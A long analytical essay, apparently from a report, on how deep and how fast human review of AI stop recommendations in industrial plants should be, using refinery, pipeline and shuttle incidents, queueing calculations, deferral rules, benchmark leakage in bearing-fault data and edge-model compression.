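The people at the afternoon meeting had hours to decide, while the evening operators had minutes, so a review that seems fast enough at 3 p.m. may be far too slow at 6 p.m. A constant failure rate does not describe such a day, because the danger grew suddenly when one action connected two pieces of equipment.

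After the accident, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that defines when operators must shut the crude unit down or put it on circulation. The CSB found that the procedure would have required one or the other before noon.

### Two pipelines and a habit of false alarms

The next case is closer to AI decision support, because software inferred the fault and people decided whether to believe it. On the afternoon of 1 October 2021, a leak alarm sounded for an underwater oil pipeline off Huntington Beach, California. Over the next 13 hours, the controllers stopped and restarted the line seven times while they looked for the cause, and they made the final shutdown at 6:04 the next morning. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2023) put the spill at 588 barrels and the damage at $160 million.

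The software compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it, allowing for changes in pressure and temperature, and raised an alarm when the difference passed a limit. The company's written procedure required controllers to shut down the line if the system indicated a leak. But the link between platform and shore often failed, which also set off alarms, including several that day. The dayshift controller told the NTSB that he did not think of a real leak "because it happens to us all the time." The software also gave the wrong location for the leak, and water had built up in the line, which added to the confusion.

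The company had trained its controllers to operate the pipeline but not specifically in computer-based leak detection. It considered that training relevant only to people who maintained the software. A reviewer without it has little basis for judging an alarm except how often earlier ones were false.

Two years later, another pipeline spilled about 1.1 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. According to NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the control system's data showed signs of a leak for more than 11 hours, but no alarm sounded. The controller doubted the data and did not shut the line down. NTSB estimated the damage at $30 million (Insurance Journal, 2025).

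In both cases, doubt about the data led to the same, more expensive decision. Suppose stopping the Californian line for a night had cost $1 million and prevented only half of the damage. Keeping it running would then have made sense only if the chance of a real leak was below one in 80. Even a controller who had seen dozens of false alarms could hardly have been that sure there was no leak.

### A stop that a controller was right to prevent

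People can also be right to overrule an automatic stop. In one well-documented case, the space shuttle *Challenger* lost one of its three main engines about six minutes after launch on 29 July 1985. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) concludes that the engine was probably healthy. The engine's computer had shut it down to prevent an explosion after two temperature sensors failed.

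A little over two minutes later, one of the two temperature sensors on a second engine failed, and the other began to show a reading near the limit. Jenny Howard, who monitored the engines from the ground, told the crew to switch off the automatic limits. The engine kept running, and the shuttle reached orbit.

Howard had better grounds than the pipeline controllers. The engine's other readings looked normal, and sensors of this type had failed on earlier flights. She also knew stopping was unsafe, because at that moment the shuttle needed two engines to reach orbit and could not make a safe emergency landing. She decided within seconds, partly because the team had practised a very similar failure in a simulator three days before the launch. Earlier in the flight, as soon as the shuttle could have landed on one engine, she had asked the crew to switch the limits back on.

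The chief of NASA's flight directors cautioned that nobody could know whether the last sensor would have stopped the engine. Howard's decision was sound either way, given what she knew. In a plant, stopping is usually the safer choice, so a reviewer needs stronger evidence to overrule a stop than Howard needed. Past false alarms alone are not enough, and the reviewer should have a separate reading showing that this particular machine is healthy.

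### Safety, restarts and reduced load

At the break-even delay, the company pays the same as it would without a review, but its compressors are less safe. With a 48-minute delay, about four of the 54 confirmed faults cause a failure during the review. The six faults that reviewers reject bring the total to about ten failures a year, compared with none if the company followed every recommendation. In each failure, the company relies on the automatic trip and the other layers of protection to keep gas from escaping.

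Even a small chance of a major accident can reverse the result. Suppose one failure in a thousand leads to a fire that costs €500 million, which is of the same order as the damage at Toledo. This adds €500,000 to the average cost of a missed fault. The review then loses €0.7 million a year, even if it causes no delay.

That calculation leaves out the value of people's lives. A company that has set a limit on how often it will tolerate a fatal accident should check that the review keeps it within that limit before counting the savings. If the review would put it over the limit, the company should act on the recommendation and examine the machine afterwards.

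A hazardous restart has the opposite effect, because it makes each unnecessary stop more costly. Start-ups are busy for operators. The console that later received the flood at the Toledo refinery averaged 31 alarms an hour in July 2022, when the refinery was restarting after planned maintenance, against about five in January. Suppose the risk and work of each restart cost €20,000, whether the machine was stopped or failed. The review then saves €4.5 million before counting the cost of delay, and the break-even delay at a rate of 0.1 per hour roughly doubles, to 100 minutes.

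A restart can also undo the benefit of a stop, as it did seven times on the Californian pipeline. It would be sensible for plants to require less evidence to stop a machine than to restart it.

Operators can often reduce the load during the review instead of choosing between running at full load and stopping. Suppose this cuts the compressors' failure rate from 0.1 to 0.025 per hour and costs €2,000 an hour in lost output. The company loses this output on all 200 recommendations, including the false ones, but the break-even delay still rises from 48 minutes to about two hours. Since reducing the load is cheap and easy to reverse, operators could do it as soon as the recommendation arrives and review only the decision to stop production.

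Engineers have to check beforehand that reducing load slows the fault. Reducing load does little for a compressor that is losing its oil supply, and a centrifugal compressor with too little flow can surge, meaning the gas repeatedly reverses direction and shakes the machine. At Toledo, the final upset began when the refinery rapidly cut the light crude oil from the tower's feed. Like a shutdown, an interim action needs a written procedure with a safe rate of change.

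### The pressure to keep running

The person who stops a compressor can see the cost the same day, but nobody sees the failure that a good stop prevented. The reviewer in the example stops a healthy machine 28 times a year but misses a real fault only about six times a year. If managers ask for an explanation after each unnecessary stop, they will question the reviewer far more often about stopping a machine than about leaving one running.

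Suppose this makes the reviewer more reluctant, so they reject 90% of false recommendations instead of 80%, but confirm only 80% of real faults instead of 90%.

| | Original reviewer | Reluctant reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary stops | 28 | 14 |
| Missed faults | 6 | 12 |
| Total stops | 82 | 62 |
| Annual cost before any delay | €7.7 million | €10.3 million |

The company now pays €0.3 million more than it would if it had no reviewer and followed every AI recommendation, but a monthly report that counts only stops would show an improvement.

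Written authority to stop does not remove this pressure. At Toledo, all employees had the right and the duty to stop unsafe work, and some procedures gave qualified operators full authority to shut down their unit. Some told investigators they had used it before. Yet the operator beside the shaking pipe asked for permission, and nobody stopped the crude unit until liquid had reached the furnaces. CSB does not list production targets among the causes, but it notes that stopping work often requires one employee to contradict a group under stress, and it advises companies not to rely on that alone.

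A company can make the decision easier by including the 28 unnecessary stops in its production plan, so that the reviewer does not have to defend each one. Managers should ask the reviewer for reasons whether a stop is confirmed or rejected, and judge either decision by what the reviewer knew at the time. The company should also set a time limit for the review, well below the break-even delay. If the reviewer has not answered by then, the operator should stop the machine without asking anyone.

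## Choosing how deep the review goes

The break-even delay limits how long a review of a recommended stop can take, but it does not determine how the reviewer should use that time. Different depths of review catch different mistakes, and the better depth can change within a shift as more cases arrive.

### Six depths

The delays in the table are for a recommendation to stop the invented compressor. They reuse the earlier figures of 2 minutes to check a reading, 10 minutes for a diagnosis and 15 minutes for a call to the vibration specialist. The veto window and the time for questions are assumed to be 5 minutes each.

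| Depth | Review delay | Errors it can catch | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | None | Patterns across many cases, too late for this one | The plant acts on every wrong recommendation |
| Act unless vetoed | 5 minutes | Mistakes that someone notices within the window | Silence passes for agreement |
| Approve one recommendation | 2 minutes | Mistakes visible on the same screen | Approval becomes a habit |
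| Diagnose first, then see the AI's answer | 10 minutes | Mistakes the reviewer would not make alone | The reviewer clings to a wrong first answer |
| Question the AI in dialogue | 7 minutes | Gaps in the AI's evidence | A fluent answer replaces a check |
| Add a second person | 25 minutes | Mistakes the first reviewer missed | Each person relies on the other |

At the figure given earlier of about €50,000 a year for each minute of delay, a 2-minute approval costs about €100,000 a year and a 25-minute review by two people costs about €1.2 million. Neither figure subtracts the savings from preventing errors.

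Engineers also sort such arrangements by level of automation, or how much of the job the machine does itself. At a low level it offers options, at a middle level it acts once a person agrees, and at a high level it acts alone. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that people's role becomes more supervisory as the level rises. But the level does not determine how deep the review goes. At the same level, approval can mean one click or a diagnosis by two people, so a procedure that requires only "a human in the loop" leaves most of the design undecided.

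### How reviewers use their time

In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops don't show how many errors each approach would catch.

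People also rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). The shift is small, and it does harm only when the AI is wrong. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses the link between time pressure and reliance to validate a new measure of reliance. It gave 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure should be higher for the first group.

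Giving reviewers more time does not reliably improve their decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when more depended on their decisions, but they also tended to follow wrong advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the most persuasive explanations slowed people down without changing their overall accuracy. Timing began only after the full explanation had appeared on the screen, so the real delay was longer. A compressor operator may therefore learn more from spending two minutes checking the cooling water reading than from spending ten minutes reading the AI's reasons.

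He and Lim (2026) argue in *From Control to Foresight* that approving recommendations one at a time gives people control without showing them the consequences. They propose showing simulated outcomes of several options. For the compressor, the screen could compare the expected bearing temperature if the operator stops it, reduces the load or waits. He and Lim did not test the idea, and they acknowledge that detailed simulations take time and that comparing several futures is mentally demanding.

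### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard as support for industrial decisions. Each of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries used one of the two tools, which drew on the same synthetic factory data. All the managers did three tasks in the same order, from easiest to hardest, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption.

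| | Chatbot: time | Dashboard: time | Chatbot: accuracy score | Dashboard: accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 s | 118 s | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 209 s | 181 s | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 380 s | 339 s | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster in the easy task. The other time differences could be due to chance, and the paper gives conflicting results on whether the accuracy difference in the easy task is real. Across all three tasks, neither interface was reliably faster or more accurate.

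The managers also found the chatbot less demanding, though the difference was smaller in the harder tasks. A reviewer who finds the work easier may wrongly assume they have also checked more.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many readings in view, while a chatbot gives answers one at a time and the user has to remember and compare them. Their chatbot used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its answers would still arrive in sequence. No one in the experiment had to accept or reject a recommendation, so it cannot show whether dialogue helps people catch an AI's errors. For the compressor, it would be sensible to use the chatbot to look up the date of the last coupling repair and a graph to judge how the shaft moves.

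### What a second person adds

No published experiment appears to have measured what a second human reviewer adds to industrial AI advice. The calculated effect depends mainly on who can order the stop. Suppose both reviewers are as accurate as the original one, approving 90% of necessary stops and rejecting 80% of unnecessary ones, and their errors are independent.

| | One reviewer | Either of two can order the stop | Both must agree |
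|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary stops | 28 | 50.4 | 5.6 |
| Missed faults | 6 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Annual cost before any delay | €7.7 million | €5.85 million | €9.55 million |

A second reviewer makes the review worse if both must agree to stop the machine, because a missed fault costs twelve times as much as a stop. If either reviewer can order the stop, the second saves €1.85 million. This also adds little delay, because the machine stops as soon as the first reviewer approves, and only the 118 rejected recommendations need a second opinion. The extra delay affects the six real faults that the first reviewer would have missed anyway.

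The second opinion is worthwhile only if it catches more than about a third of the first reviewer's wrong rejections. Catching them is harder if both reviewers look at the same screen.

Several AIs are not a substitute for a second person. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 decisions, answering each time before they saw AI advice. The experiment measured pressure to conform to a majority of AIs separately from accuracy, which is sensible because models trained on similar data can agree on the same wrong answer.

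### When a case is worth reviewing

A plant should send a case to a person only if the expected correction is worth more than the expected loss from waiting. For a recommended stop, with *p* as the chance that the fault is real, the two sides are

*expected correction = (1 − p) × 0.8 × €50,000 − p × 0.1 × €550,000*

*expected loss from waiting = p × 0.9 × €550,000 × share of faults that fail during the review*

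The first line is what the plant saves when the reviewer prevents unnecessary stops, minus what it loses when the reviewer rejects real faults.

| Chance that the fault is real | Expected correction | Longest worthwhile delay at 0.1 failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €30,500 | 9.6 hours |
| 20% | €21,000 | 2.4 hours |
| 30% | €11,500 | 48 minutes |
| 40% | €2,000 | 6 minutes |
| 50% | −€7,500 | None |

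The 30% row represents the average recommendation, so it gives the same 48 minutes as before. Above about 42%, this reviewer does more harm than good even if the review causes no delay, and the operator should stop the machine at once. The table assumes that the AI's probabilities are right and that the reviewer is equally accurate in every row, and a plant has to check both assumptions.

### How a queue changes the answer

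The delay depends on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose one reviewer handles all the AI's advice, including alarms and maintenance, and needs 10 minutes per case on average, which is a capacity of 6 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and the time for each also varies at random, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

*1 ÷ (6 − cases arriving per hour)*

| | Quiet shift | Upset |
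|---|---|---|
| Cases arriving per hour | 3 | 5 |
| Share of time the reviewer is busy | 50% | 83% |
| Average time from arrival to decision | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Confirmed faults that fail while waiting | about 3% | about 9% |
| Annual result if every shift were like this | +€1.3 million | −€0.4 million |

At break-even, 7.7% of confirmed faults fail during the review. The same reviewer, working with the same care, therefore saves money on a quiet shift and loses it in an upset. The 60 minutes is a long-run average that the queue takes hours to reach, so the first cases in an upset wait less. If more than 6 cases an hour continue to arrive, the queue keeps growing.

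An extra case also delays the cases behind it. On the quiet shift, it spends 20 minutes waiting and under review, and adds a total of 20 minutes to the other cases. During the upset, it spends an hour and adds five hours to the others. A maintenance question that could have waited until Monday may therefore delay other cases by far more than the ten minutes it takes to review.

Long cases make the wait worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to the review of AI output:

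*average wait before review = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time*

Here c² is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. It equals 1 in the calculation above. If nine cases in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average review still takes 10 minutes, but c² rises to 2.25. With 5 cases an hour, the average time to a decision increases from 60 to 91 minutes. If the plant could recognise the long cases on arrival and send them to someone else, the average time to a decision for the rest would be less than 7 minutes.

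Bartolucci and Vivo also predict that busy reviewers will check less. In their model, a reviewer examines an output only if the chance of an error exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises as time for the rest of the queue becomes scarcer. In one example, a larger share of risky cases raised the threshold from 11% to 33%, so more cases passed unchecked when more were wrong. The prediction is theoretical and uses no data from real reviewers, but it is consistent with the pathology experiment, in which participants relied more on AI under time pressure.

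The simplest remedy for the compressors is to review stop recommendations first. They arrive only about once every two days, so they barely delay other cases. If the reviewer turns to the stop after finishing the current case, the average time to a decision during an upset is 18 minutes instead of 60, and only about 3% of confirmed faults end in failure. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average for all cases to 12 minutes. If both reviewers had to review every case in turn, the average would double to two hours.

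### Sending only some cases to a person

The simplest way to route cases is to set a confidence threshold. Cases where the AI's confidence is above the threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. This fails if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) had language models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. This worked reasonably well for mathematics, but on medical multiple-choice questions, two of the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed.

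Learned deferral replaces the fixed threshold with a rule learned from past cases. Most versions assign a fixed cost to a person's attention. Saketos and colleagues let that cost depend on the queue. Their rule sends a case to a person only if the expected cost of the AI's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the added waiting, so it sends fewer cases as the queue grows.

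By the same calculation, a review of the compressor case is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is below 36% with the quiet shift's average delay, or below 29% with the upset's delay. These limits include only the delay to the case itself, so they should be lower if the case also delays others.

If the AI gets a few easy cases right, a learned rule may stop sending similar ones for review. The plant would then never discover later mistakes in those cases, because it finds out whether the AI was right only when someone reviews the case. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. For example, 18 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 68%, so a cautious rule would keep sending such cases for review for a while.

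In simulations of 100,000 questions, trusting the agreement score for the medical questions produced 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning rule. The simulations assumed that experts are always right, which no plant can assume about its reviewers. A simpler safeguard is to also send a random sample of high-confidence cases to a person on shifts when the queue is short.

Routing can also divide up a single case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this human dispatching. The AI assesses every aspect of a case, and a person assesses only a few of them. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is roughly

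*(effect on the outcome)² × variation in human judgement that the AI's assessment does not explain*

A fact is worth a person's time to check if it varies from case to case, affects the diagnosis and is something the AI may be unable to detect, such as whether a mounting bolt is loose. The size of the disagreement between the person and the AI doesn't matter by itself. If the compressor's AI always reads vibration 10% too high, engineers can correct for that without asking anyone.

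Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 scientific papers submitted to a conference, using ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human assessments of three aspects predicted the reviewers' overall score almost as well as assessments of all ten. A language model had extracted these assessments from finished reviews, so the results are probably better than a plant could expect from live use. If asking fewer questions cut the compressor review from 10 minutes to 4, the average time to a decision at 5 cases an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 6.

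### When nobody answers in time

Every review needs a default action for when its time limit passes. An approval screen and a veto screen may look almost identical, so operators have to know whether the compressor will keep running or stop if they don't respond.

A stop is worth its cost when the chance of a real fault is at least one in twelve. The chance is far higher than that for the average recommended stop, so the company should stop by default. Where a stop is more expensive, reducing the load may be the better default.

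A time limit caps the harm from a long queue, but it can also remove the review without anyone noticing. With a 30-minute limit, about 22% of cases would time out on the quiet shift and 61% in the upset, though these figures don't account for the queue getting shorter as those cases leave it. In the upset, the AI would be making most of the decisions, and the plant should record them as the AI's. Many cases can also time out close together, so the control system needs a limit on how many machines it will stop at once.

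Advice to keep running needs a different default, because otherwise a reviewer's failure to respond would count as confirmation that nothing is wrong. It would be safer to let the approval expire, take a new reading and put the case back in the queue with a higher priority if the vibration has risen.

### Automatic checks before the person looks

Software can reject some bad advice before a reviewer spends time on it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check on a language model's proposals. The first, a symbolic check, compares the proposal with a description of the plant to confirm, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one. This takes almost no time but cannot predict how the process will react. The second, a simulation,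 takes longer but can show that a cooler is already at its limit and cannot reach the proposed temperature.

If a proposal fails a check, the software tells the model why and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, an engineered safety response takes over. Vyas and colleagues designed this so that recovery would not have to wait for a person, and they give no performance figures. The same checks could run before a human review. If they removed one in five cases from the queue during the upset, the average time to a decision would fall from 60 to 30 minutes.

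Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, timed a workflow of this kind on four virtual production lines that sort surgical instruments. A language model turns an operator's request into several plans, a digital twin (a simulation of the equipment) tests them, and the operator decides whether to adopt the best one.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| First response that the operator can act on | 12.94 s |
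| Simulation and its evidence, without start-up | 164.39 s |
| Whole test process, from request to final record | 607.69 s |

The first response, at 13 seconds, may be a question or a refusal rather than usable advice. The averages come from different sets of cases, so they can't be added or subtracted, and none includes the time a person needs to read and judge the result. Even without that time, the full process takes longer than the four spare minutes in the compressor's response to hot oil. It would fit a vibration diagnosis, where an operator could write down their own diagnosis while the simulation runs, so diagnosing first would add little delay.

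The system's checks caught seven of eight invalid requests and blocked plans that could not meet the required output, but only three of ten requests for a new plan went through without manual correction. All 12 structured outputs had the right format, but 13 of 27 cases failed a check of their meaning. In one case, the researchers, who acted as the operators, asked the system to handle everything except scissors first. The model turned this into "first come, first served", so the digital twin tested the wrong plan. A reviewer therefore needs to see how the software interpreted the request, next to the simulation results.

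### From approval to direct control

Google removed the approval step from one industrial process, data centre cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, developed in 2016 to recommend more efficient cooling settings. Managers decided whether to apply each recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the recommendations cut the energy used by those cooling systems by around 40%. In August 2018, Google announced that the AI now controlled cooling directly at several data centres.

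Both accounts date from the day of the announcement, so they cannot show whether the savings lasted or how often operators later took back control. The change still makes sense under the rule for reviewing a case. Cooling settings need frequent, small adjustments, and a slightly wrong setting wastes some energy until the next adjustment. Having a person approve each adjustment can prevent little harm and adds a delay every time.

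Small adjustments to the compressor's oil cooler valve might qualify for direct control if they stay within limits set by engineers and the automatic trip remains separate. Stopping the compressor does not qualify, because each unnecessary stop costs €50,000 and nobody can undo it five minutes later.

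## From simulation to edge hardware and working shifts

Most accuracy figures for AI diagnosis come from simulations or laboratory recordings, and most figures for human reviewers come from short exercises. In a plant, faults are less clear-cut, the computer beside the machine is less powerful, and the person on shift has other work and no reason to expect a fault. Any of these differences can make a review stage that worked in simulation less effective.

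### What the benchmark data contain

Kim ran the main test of language models as reviewers on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company published in 1993. It models a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a compressor that recycles gas, with 41 measurements and 12 control settings. The user can switch on any of 20 disturbances, such as a change in cooling water temperature, a sticking valve or a slow drift in the chemical reaction.

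The simulation shows how a disturbance spreads through connected equipment, which a recording of one bearing cannot do. But every fault starts at a known time and has a correct label. The commonly used data also contain only one reading every three minutes, so they cannot test responses needed within seconds.

The Case Western Reserve University recordings come from real hardware, a small electric motor on a laboratory bench. Researchers cut pits, mostly between 0.18 and 0.53 mm across, into its ball bearings and recorded the vibration under four loads. A single pit with clean edges is probably easier to recognise than months of uneven wear. The motor's speed also varied by less than 4% across the four loads, from 1,730 to 1,797 turns a minute.

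Both collections contain far more faults than a plant would. In Kim's test, 125 of the 150 simulated runs had one. Suppose a model catches 95% of faults and correctly clears 95% of healthy cases. If half of the test cases are faulty, 95% of its warnings are right. If one case in a hundred is faulty, which is still a lot for a compressor that the AI checks every hour, only 16% are right. The reviewer then spends most of the time on false alarms, even though the model hasn't changed.

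### How shared recordings inflate accuracy

Data leakage occurs when a model's training data contain information about the test data that the model would not have in real use. Bearing studies are especially prone to it because researchers usually cut each long recording into short windows and divide the windows at random between training and testing. If neighbouring windows overlap by half and 80% of all windows go into training, about 96% of the test windows share data with at least one training window.

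Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because a model can still learn to recognise an individual bearing, perhaps from some quirk of its mounting, and associate it with the fault that bearing had. The model then gets excellent results when tested on the same bearings but is useless on a new one.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, recommend splitting the data by bearing, so that all recordings from one bearing go into either training or testing. They cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% after researchers split the data more strictly. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) also reports worse results on every measure with a split by bearing.

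Part of such a drop could occur because keeping some bearings for testing leaves fewer for training, which usually makes a model worse. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. The same model did worse on bearings it had not trained on, so leakage accounts for the difference. They also found that the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive for performance, so more recordings of the same bearing are a poor substitute for recordings of different ones.

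Reviews that Vieira and colleagues cite found this problem in 40 of 41 studies that used the Case Western data, and found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. Vieira and colleagues also found the problem in most of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined themselves. The Case Western data are hard to split cleanly because they include only one healthy bearing set-up. A partial remedy is to have the model classify each type of fault separately as present or absent. A bearing with a damaged inner ring then serves as an example of an undamaged outer ring, and the model can also report two faults at once.

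Leakage can lead a plant to the wrong decision about review. The compressor's reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and wrongly changes 5% of its right ones. If the AI is 99% accurate, as a test with leakage might indicate, review lowers accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the plant should drop the review. If the AI is actually 60% accurate on new bearings, the same review raises accuracy by 13 points. A company with a fleet of compressors should therefore keep some machines entirely out of the training data and test the AI on those.

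### When operating conditions change

A model can also be less accurate when a familiar machine runs at a new speed or load. In *Syn-Diag*, Jia, Liang and Yu (2025) fine-tuned a fault diagnosis model on Case Western recordings at one speed and tested it at another. Accuracy averaged 97.3% across the 12 possible pairs, compared with 98.2% when the model was tested at the same speed.

The loss is small, but the test was easy, because the speeds differ by less than 4% and an earlier stage of training had already used examples from all four. The categories were also so narrow, such as an inner-ring fault of one particular size at the motor end, that the training and test recordings almost certainly came from the same bearings. The result gives little reason to expect good diagnoses when a compressor slows to 80% of its normal speed.

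A change of task can reduce performance much more. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested small language models on two kinds of diagnosis from computer operations, with the same procedure and 12-step limit. The best models found the cause of unexpected cloud costs in roughly 56–63% of cases, but the cause of faults in computer systems in only about 6–10%. Diagnosing the faults required combining several kinds of evidence, as diagnosing a compressor does.

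A plant should measure a model's accuracy separately for start-up, low load, hot weather and the weeks after an overhaul. A model that fails at every start-up could still have high average accuracy over a year of mostly steady running.

### What compression does to a model

Edge hardware has limited memory, so engineers often must shrink a model to fit. One method, quantisation, stores the numbers inside the model, called weights, less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The model also gets faster, because the processor has less data to fetch from memory for each word the model produces.

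Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, measured the effect on a 14-billion-weight model that diagnoses faults in charging stations. The compressed versions keep the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

| Precision | Size | Diagnostic accuracy | Typical time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 28.0 GB | 89.4% | 142 ms |
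| 8-bit | 14.0 GB | 89.1% | 68 ms |
| Mostly 5-bit | 9.8 GB | 88.4% | 42 ms |
| Mostly 4-bit | 8.2 GB | 87.6% | 28 ms |

Reducing the model from 16-bit to 8-bit precision halves its size with almost no loss of accuracy. The 4-bit version is five times as fast as the original but makes 18 more errors per thousand diagnoses, an increase of about a sixth. It may also make errors on different cases, so a reviewer who has learned the original model's weaknesses may look for the wrong errors.

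The other common method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one. In Syn-Diag, the small model learns to reproduce the large model's internal description of a vibration signal, and both models pass that description to the same final classifier. Jia and colleagues report that this cut memory use by 83%, from 15.11 to 2.53 GB, and roughly halved the time for one diagnosis, from 47.2 to 24.0 milliseconds. They timed both models on the same platform and don't name an edge device, so diagnosis may take longer on a computer in a plant.

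With five training examples per category, the small model was as accurate as the large one at all four Case Western speeds. With one example, accuracy at one speed fell from 97.2% to 90.8%. Compression may therefore reduce accuracy most for rare faults, for which a plant has few examples.

A smaller model can be slower than a larger one. In the tests by Wang and Woisetschläger, a model with 7 billion weights matched the 33.9% accuracy of one with 32 billion and took 1.45 seconds per task instead of 6.22. But a third, with 3.8 billion weights, took 27 seconds and was less accurate. Small models can lose time by using tools incorrectly or taking extra steps. All of these times come from a powerful workstation that stood in for edge hardware.

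### Lower confidence, more work for the reviewer

A change in the model's confidence can alter the reviewer's workload, even if accuracy stays the same, when cases are routed by a confidence threshold. The charging-station system carries out routine repairs by itself when its confidence is at least 85%. Between 70% and 85%, it waits up to four hours for a person's approval, and below 70% it passes the case to a person.

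These thresholds make sense only if the model is right about 85% of the time when its confidence is 85%. Cherifi adjusts the confidence with a formula that has one constant, *T*, fitted on cases kept out of training:

*adjusted log-odds = raw log-odds ÷ T*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. If *T* is 0.65, for example, a raw confidence of 82% becomes 91%. The diagnosis is the same, but the system now acts on it without human review.

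When Cherifi removed this adjustment, accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.1%, but the share of incidents that the system resolved without a person fell from 78% to 42.8%. Suppose the compressors' AI produced 12 cases an hour, resolved the same shares of them, and sent the rest to one reviewer who handles six an hour. With the adjustment, 2.6 cases an hour would need review, and each would take 18 minutes on average, including the wait. Without it, 6.9 cases an hour would need review, and the queue would grow without limit.

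Compression can have a similar effect because it changes the numbers the model uses to calculate its confidence. The comparison of precisions above covers only size, accuracy and speed, so it would not reveal this. Compression can also make a model overconfident, so that it sends fewer cases to the reviewer. Engineers may mistake this for an improvement until someone inspects the machines and finds the model's errors. They should fit the adjustment again after compressing a model.

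### From the sensor to the action

The 28 milliseconds for the charging-station model is only the time until the first token. The whole process up to that point, including searching technical documents and choosing an action, typically takes 67 milliseconds. The model then generates about 38 tokens a second, so a 200-token explanation takes about five seconds. On a different edge computer, which manages 12 tokens a second, the same explanation takes about 17 seconds.

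An automatic action can start before the explanation is written, because the system reads the type of fault from the first token. A person also hardly has to wait if the screen shows the words as they arrive, since even 12 tokens a second is faster than most people read.

Cherifi obtained these times and accuracies in controlled tests with 18,000 labelled incidents. Running for 72 hours without a network connection is a design target, and the projected cost savings come from a model of a hypothetical network of 1,000 chargers. None of the figures come from chargers in public use. Cherifi founded the company that develops the system and carried out the evaluation alone.

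The next table applies the charging-station times to a recommendation to stop the hypothetical compressor. The one-second vibration sample and half-second network delay are assumptions, though the delay is within the study's range of 200 to 800 milliseconds for a cloud connection. The two-minute figure for checking one other reading is the same one used earlier.

| Step | AI beside the machine | AI in a remote data centre |
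|---|---|---|
| Collect a vibration sample | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Send data and receive the result | None | 0.50 s |
| Reach a diagnosis | 0.07 s | 0.30 s |
| **Automatic action can start after** | **1.07 s** | **1.80 s** |
| Write the explanation | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Person checks another reading | 120 s | 120 s |
| **Reviewed action can start after** | **126.4 s** | **127.1 s** |

With a person in the process, the edge computer saves 0.7 seconds out of more than two minutes. At the earlier figure of €50,000 a year for each minute of delay, that saving is worth about €600 a year. The company would gain far more by putting the second reading on the same screen as the recommendation.

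When no person reviews the output, the edge computer cuts the time to act by 40%. This could matter when load must be reduced quickly, though the safety instrumented system should still handle the trip. A faster chip would save almost no additional time, because collecting the vibration sample takes nearly all of the remaining time.

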